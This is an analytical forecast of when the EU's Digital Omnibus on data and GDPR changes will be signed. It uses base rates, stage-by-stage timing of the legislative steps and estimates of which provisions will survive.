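
The Council has agreed on a negotiating position, but Parliament has not. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a Council working group discussed the proposal at seven meetings between January and June 2026, and Cyprus, which then held the presidency, wrote five compromise texts. In June, the presidency asked ambassadors to approve the last text. MLex reported that they did not, and agreement came only on 21 October, under Ireland's presidency. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

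Parliament started late on the file. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* reported that Parliament's committees still disagreed in the spring about who should handle it. The industry and civil liberties committees now share it, and their rapporteurs published a joint draft on 25 June. A third committee voted on its opinion on 10 November, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker*. Rudl reported in October that Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the talks paused in early December after a split inside the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group.

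### The procedure

The forecast takes six steps:

1. Define the event, and name the record that will settle it.
2. Choose a reference class and read the chance of adoption from the duration curve.
3. Allow for proposals that never pass.
4. List the stages that remain and time each one from similar laws.
5. Adjust for the calendar, combine the results, and give a date range and a probability.
6. Sort the provisions by which institutions support them, and give each a chance of surviving.

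The forecast event is the signature of an act under procedure 2025/0360(COD) that, as published in the Official Journal, changes at least one article of the GDPR. The GDPR condition matters because lawmakers could drop the disputed GDPR changes and pass only the rules on data sharing.

### What the averages give

The reference class could be all EU laws, laws like this one, or other simplification packages. Using the simplification packages could make the forecast too early, because most are recent and the files that finish first are the easy or urgent ones. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus simplification legislative packages* (2026), a progress report from June, covers 21 files. The AI half of this package took less than eight months, but the data half has already been pending for longer than the AI half took to be signed.

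The proposal's title names eleven laws to amend or repeal, which make a natural comparison group. They include the GDPR, the Data Act and the 2002 ePrivacy Directive on cookies and confidential communications. Three of them took 14 months from proposal to signature, and the GDPR took 51. The median is 21 months and the average is 22, almost the same as for EU laws in general. The list leaves out proposals that failed, most obviously the ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to replace the ePrivacy Directive. With that proposal included, one in twelve failed, close to the general rate of one in ten.

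Since the two classes agree, this forecast uses the curve for all laws. On that curve, a proposal still pending after a year has a 61% chance of passing within the next year and an 87% chance within the next two. If one proposal in ten never passes, 81 of every 100 are still pending after a year. Lawmakers adopt 44 of those within the next year and 62 within the next two, so the chances fall to 54% and 77%.

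The factors known to be associated with how quickly EU laws are adopted hardly change this. The Digital Omnibus amends existing laws, and national leaders mentioned it early, both of which are associated with faster adoption. It was also in the Commission's work programme and drew wide press attention, which are associated with slower adoption.

### The stages that remain

The curve ignores the fact that Parliament has no position. After that vote come the trilogues, the final votes and the signature, and five earlier laws show how long these take:

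| Law | Months from the second negotiating position to the deal | Months from deal to signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| DSA | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Digital Markets Act | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| AI Act | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved quickly because the high-risk rules were about to start. The data half has no such deadline, so nine to twelve months from Parliament's vote to signing is a better guide. If Parliament votes in February 2027 as planned, the law will probably be signed between November 2027 and February 2028.

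Parliament will probably be late. Its votes on the AI Act came two or three months after the dates reporters gave, even when those dates were only weeks away, and its committee vote on the GDPR came six months after the tentative date. The pause in December makes February even less likely. The full Parliament could also reject the committees' text. According to FiscalNote's *EU simplification agenda*, it did so in autumn 2025 with an earlier simplification package, on companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their suppliers, and had to vote again in November. In the previous term, all 20 challenges to committee mandates had failed.

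The next table gives rough probabilities based on this. They are judgments, and readers can change any of them and recalculate.

| When Parliament adopts its position | Chance | Signed by early Dec 2027, if so | Signed by early Dec 2028, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of March 2027 | 30% | 50% | 95% |
| April to July 2027 | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| September to December 2027 | 15% | 0% | 70% |
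| Later or never | 15% | 0% | 15% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 21% chance of signature within a year and 77% within two. The two-year figure matches the curve, but the one-year figure is far below the curve's 54%.

### Presidencies, leaders and elections

Lithuania takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, Greece in July and Italy in January 2028. Presidencies like to finish files before they hand over, as they did with the GDPR and the AI Act. A vote in Parliament by March would give Lithuania three or four months to reach a deal by June, about as long as the DSA took. A deal in December 2027, under Greece, looks more likely. The formal steps would then take four to six months, so the law would be signed between April and June 2028.

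In March 2026 national leaders asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of the year. An early mention by leaders is usually a good sign, but they named the whole programme and singled out only the AI half, and the link between early mentions and speed will have faded by mid-2027. The call is a reason not to raise the estimated risk of failure, despite the ePrivacy Regulation's history, but it should otherwise have little effect on the forecast.

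The European elections of June 2029 are too far off to hurry anyone in 2027, but they will matter if the file is still open in autumn 2028. Negotiators will then have a reason to finish by the last plenary sessions in spring 2029. If they miss those, the next Parliament will have to decide whether to continue work on it.

### The date

The forecast gives the stage-by-stage estimate three quarters of the weight and the curve one quarter, for reasons explained below. The resulting chance of signature is about 30% by early December 2027 and 77% by early December 2028. The most likely time is spring 2028, about 29 months after the proposal, which would be slower than about four in five of the laws that pass. There is a 70% chance of signature between September 2027 and December 2028, about a 7% chance of an earlier date, about an 11% chance of a later one, and a 12% chance that no such law is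 ever signed.

The one-year figure depends heavily on the weights. With no weight on the curve it would be 21%, and with equal weights 38%.

The forecast depends mainly on when Parliament votes. If it votes by March, the chance of signature by early December 2027 should rise to about half. If it has not adopted a position when its 2027 summer break begins, the chance drops almost to zero.

Companies will care more about when the rules apply. The Commission wanted its cookie rules to start six months after entry into force, which on this forecast means no earlier than late 2028. Negotiators could lengthen that gap, as they did for the DSA, where it went from three months to fifteen. The Council also wants to keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive, which each country has to write into its own law, and that could easily delay them until 2029 or later.

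### Which provisions will survive

Parliament has not yet adopted a position, so sorting the provisions means guessing part of it from the rapporteurs' draft. That draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the changes meant to ease GDPR compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the draft also adds rules on companies that broker data and on oversight under the Data Act.

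In earlier laws, rules that both institutions wanted nearly always survived. Some rules that only one wanted disappeared, but they often survived in a narrower form, as Parliament's advertising limits did in the DSA. Rules that neither wanted almost never survived.

| Provision | Who supports it | Chance it is in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the data-sharing laws into the Data Act | Probably both | 90% |
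| More cookies exempt from consent | Council, and probably Parliament | 80% |
| A minimum wait before a site asks about cookies again | Council (four months); Parliament undecided | 75% |
| A clause specifically on training AI with personal data | Council; Parliament doubtful | 65% |
| A new GDPR article on pseudonymisation | Council; Parliament undecided | 65% |
| Easier transfers of personal data abroad for tax purposes | Council's June draft | 55% |
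| One EU contact point for reporting incidents | Commission; Council prefers national ones | 30% |
| A browser signal that websites must respect | Commission; Parliament undecided | 20% |
| A narrower definition of personal data | Commission only | 5% |

The narrower definition of personal data is the change least likely to become law. The Council removed it, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed it in a joint opinion. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". To restore it, Parliament would have to go against its own rapporteurs' draft.

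The browser signal has more support. Rudl reported that civil society groups welcomed only this part of the package, because it could spare users repeated cookie banners. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, the Council's June text dropped it after heavy lobbying in which Google was prominent. It can now return only if Parliament insists. France and Germany both oppose it. Germany, Austria and Estonia already voted against the Council's position, for their own reasons. With France, they would be four countries with just over 35% of the EU's population, which is enough to block a deal. A Council negotiator would therefore find it hard to give way on the signal.

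The Council's drafts changed direction on the AI training clause. A May compromise deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026). In June, Denmark complained that little simplification was left and noted that the article on AI had gone (Council of the EU, *Written comments/suggestions from Member States on Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). The Irish presidency then circulated wording friendlier to AI companies, which the privacy campaign group noyb attacked as "digital expropriation" after it leaked.

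The October position lets companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right for people to object. The forecast is a 65% chance that the GDPR will include some wording on AI training. The practical difference may be smaller than the dispute suggests, because the Council's legal basis is the existing Article 6, which companies can already try to rely on.

The Commission proposed a six-month wait between cookie requests and the Council four months, while Germany wanted three. If the final law has such a rule, there is perhaps an 85% chance that the wait will be between four and six months. The remaining 15% allows for a result outside the range of the Commission's and Council's proposals, as happened with the GDPR's age of consent.

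### A rule nobody has proposed

The GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus on AI each ended up with at least one important rule that was not in the Commission's proposal: respectively, the age of 16, the crisis mechanism, the computing threshold and the ban on apps that create fake nude images. Four out of four does not make it certain that the next law will too. A common correction, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance at (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%.

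That is too high for the Digital Omnibus. The four laws are in the sample partly because people fought over them, and some of their surprises first appeared in a negotiating position. The Omnibus already has one such addition. In June the presidency drafted a small change to Article 49 of the GDPR because several governments wanted to protect their agreements to exchange tax data with other countries, although the Commission had not proposed any change to that chapter. A forecast made in December 2026 must count only rules missing from every text published so far. A chance of about 60% that at least one important rule of that kind will appear seems reasonable.

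Such a rule would probably follow an outside event, so it would most likely appear in a chapter that lawmakers have already opened. For example, a large cyberattack during the trilogues could change the part on incident reporting, and a scandal over training data could change the part on AI.

### What others predict

Few people have forecast a date for this proposal, and no forecasting platform seems to have a prominent question about it. Most law firms and trade bodies drew up calendars for the AI half instead. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* called its February 2026 calendar for that law "speculative". *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide deck from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, forecast a deal on 28 April, a committee vote in May, the full Parliament's vote in June, and publication in July. The deal came in May and the committee vote in June,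 but the full Parliament's vote and publication came on time.

| Date made | Who | Forecast or target for the data half | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Agence Europe | A "long, difficult and potentially explosive" debate in Parliament | Right so far, but open-ended |
| Mar 2026 | EU leaders | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Out of reach |
| May 2026 | Khoshbakht | Adoption in late 2026 or 2027 | Open |
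| June 2026 | Council presidency | Council position in June | October (+4 months) |
| Oct 2026 | Rudl | Parliament's position in February 2027 | Open, but talks paused |

The Agence Europe forecast comes from *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. Only Khoshbakht (2026), on a small software company's blog, gave a full window for adoption, on the condition that the file does not stall in trilogue. In the forecast above, adoption in that window has only about a one-in-three chance. Khoshbakht's prediction that the law will enter into force in 2027 or 2028 is much more likely to be right.

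### Are major technology laws too unusual for averages?

Critics of base rates can point out that a forecast based on the average for all laws would have been about two and a half years too early for the GDPR and a year and a half too early for the AI Act. Only a handful of laws are comparable, each with its own politics, and a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among them. A forecaster who compared the Digital Omnibus with the GDPR and the ePrivacy Regulation, because governments resisted both, would expect it in 2030 or never, while one who used the AI half as the comparison would have expected it in July 2026.

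The objection is right about small classes of laws. It is weaker against the general average, since the eleven laws named in the proposal's title have almost the same average. Using averages also stops forecasters from treating every file as special in whichever direction suits them. The critics do show that some disputed laws take much longer than others, which calls for a wider range and a later central date. The forecast of spring 2028 is already eight months later than the average would give.

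### Do insiders know better?

People close to the negotiations clearly had better information about the content of this law than any average could provide. In late 2025, around the time of the proposal, a Council working document showed that most governments refused to reopen the GDPR but would accept specific adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application*. When the Council dropped the new definition of personal data, Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* called it no great surprise. A statistic on how many of a proposal's words survive would not have identified that clause.

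Insiders did worse on dates. Leaders asked for a deal by the end of 2026, and the presidency expected its mandate in June. Both had an interest in sounding optimistic and depended on other people to meet those dates. The earlier laws allow a rough comparison between the curve and forecasts based on each law's progress. The table shows each law about a year after it was proposed, with the curve's median date for a proposal still pending at that age.

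| Law | Curve's median date | Error in months | Forecast or target from people following the file | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Oct 2013 | +30 | Reding: complete by June 2014 | +22 |
| DSA | Sept 2022 | +1 | Vestager: in force in Jan 2023 | −2 |
| AI Act | Jan 2023 | +17 | Ada Lovelace Institute: first half of 2023 | +12 |

People following the file came closer than the curve on the two slow laws and about matched it on the DSA, so the stage-by-stage estimate gets most of the weight here. The table would support giving the curve less than a quarter of the weight. But these laws are well known partly because two of them were slow, and most EU laws are not, so it is sensible to keep some weight on the general average to avoid relying too much on famous cases.

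Both methods also gave dates that were too early for the GDPR and the AI Act, and averaging two such forecasts still gives a date that is too early. It helps more to rely on insiders for what they can observe, such as which governments object and which drafts exist, and to estimate the timing of the remaining steps from past laws. An official date for a step that another institution must take, such as the February date for Parliament's vote, is best read as the earliest likely date.

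The weights should change as a law advances. When a law is proposed, the average for all laws should get most of the weight, because almost nothing else is known and the Commission's own dates have been less accurate. Once one institution has a position, the remaining steps should get more weight, and once both do, the negotiators' calendar is usually accurate to within a few months. After a provisional agreement, the average adds nothing, and the forecaster only has to count the formal steps and allow for the small chance that governments refuse the deal.
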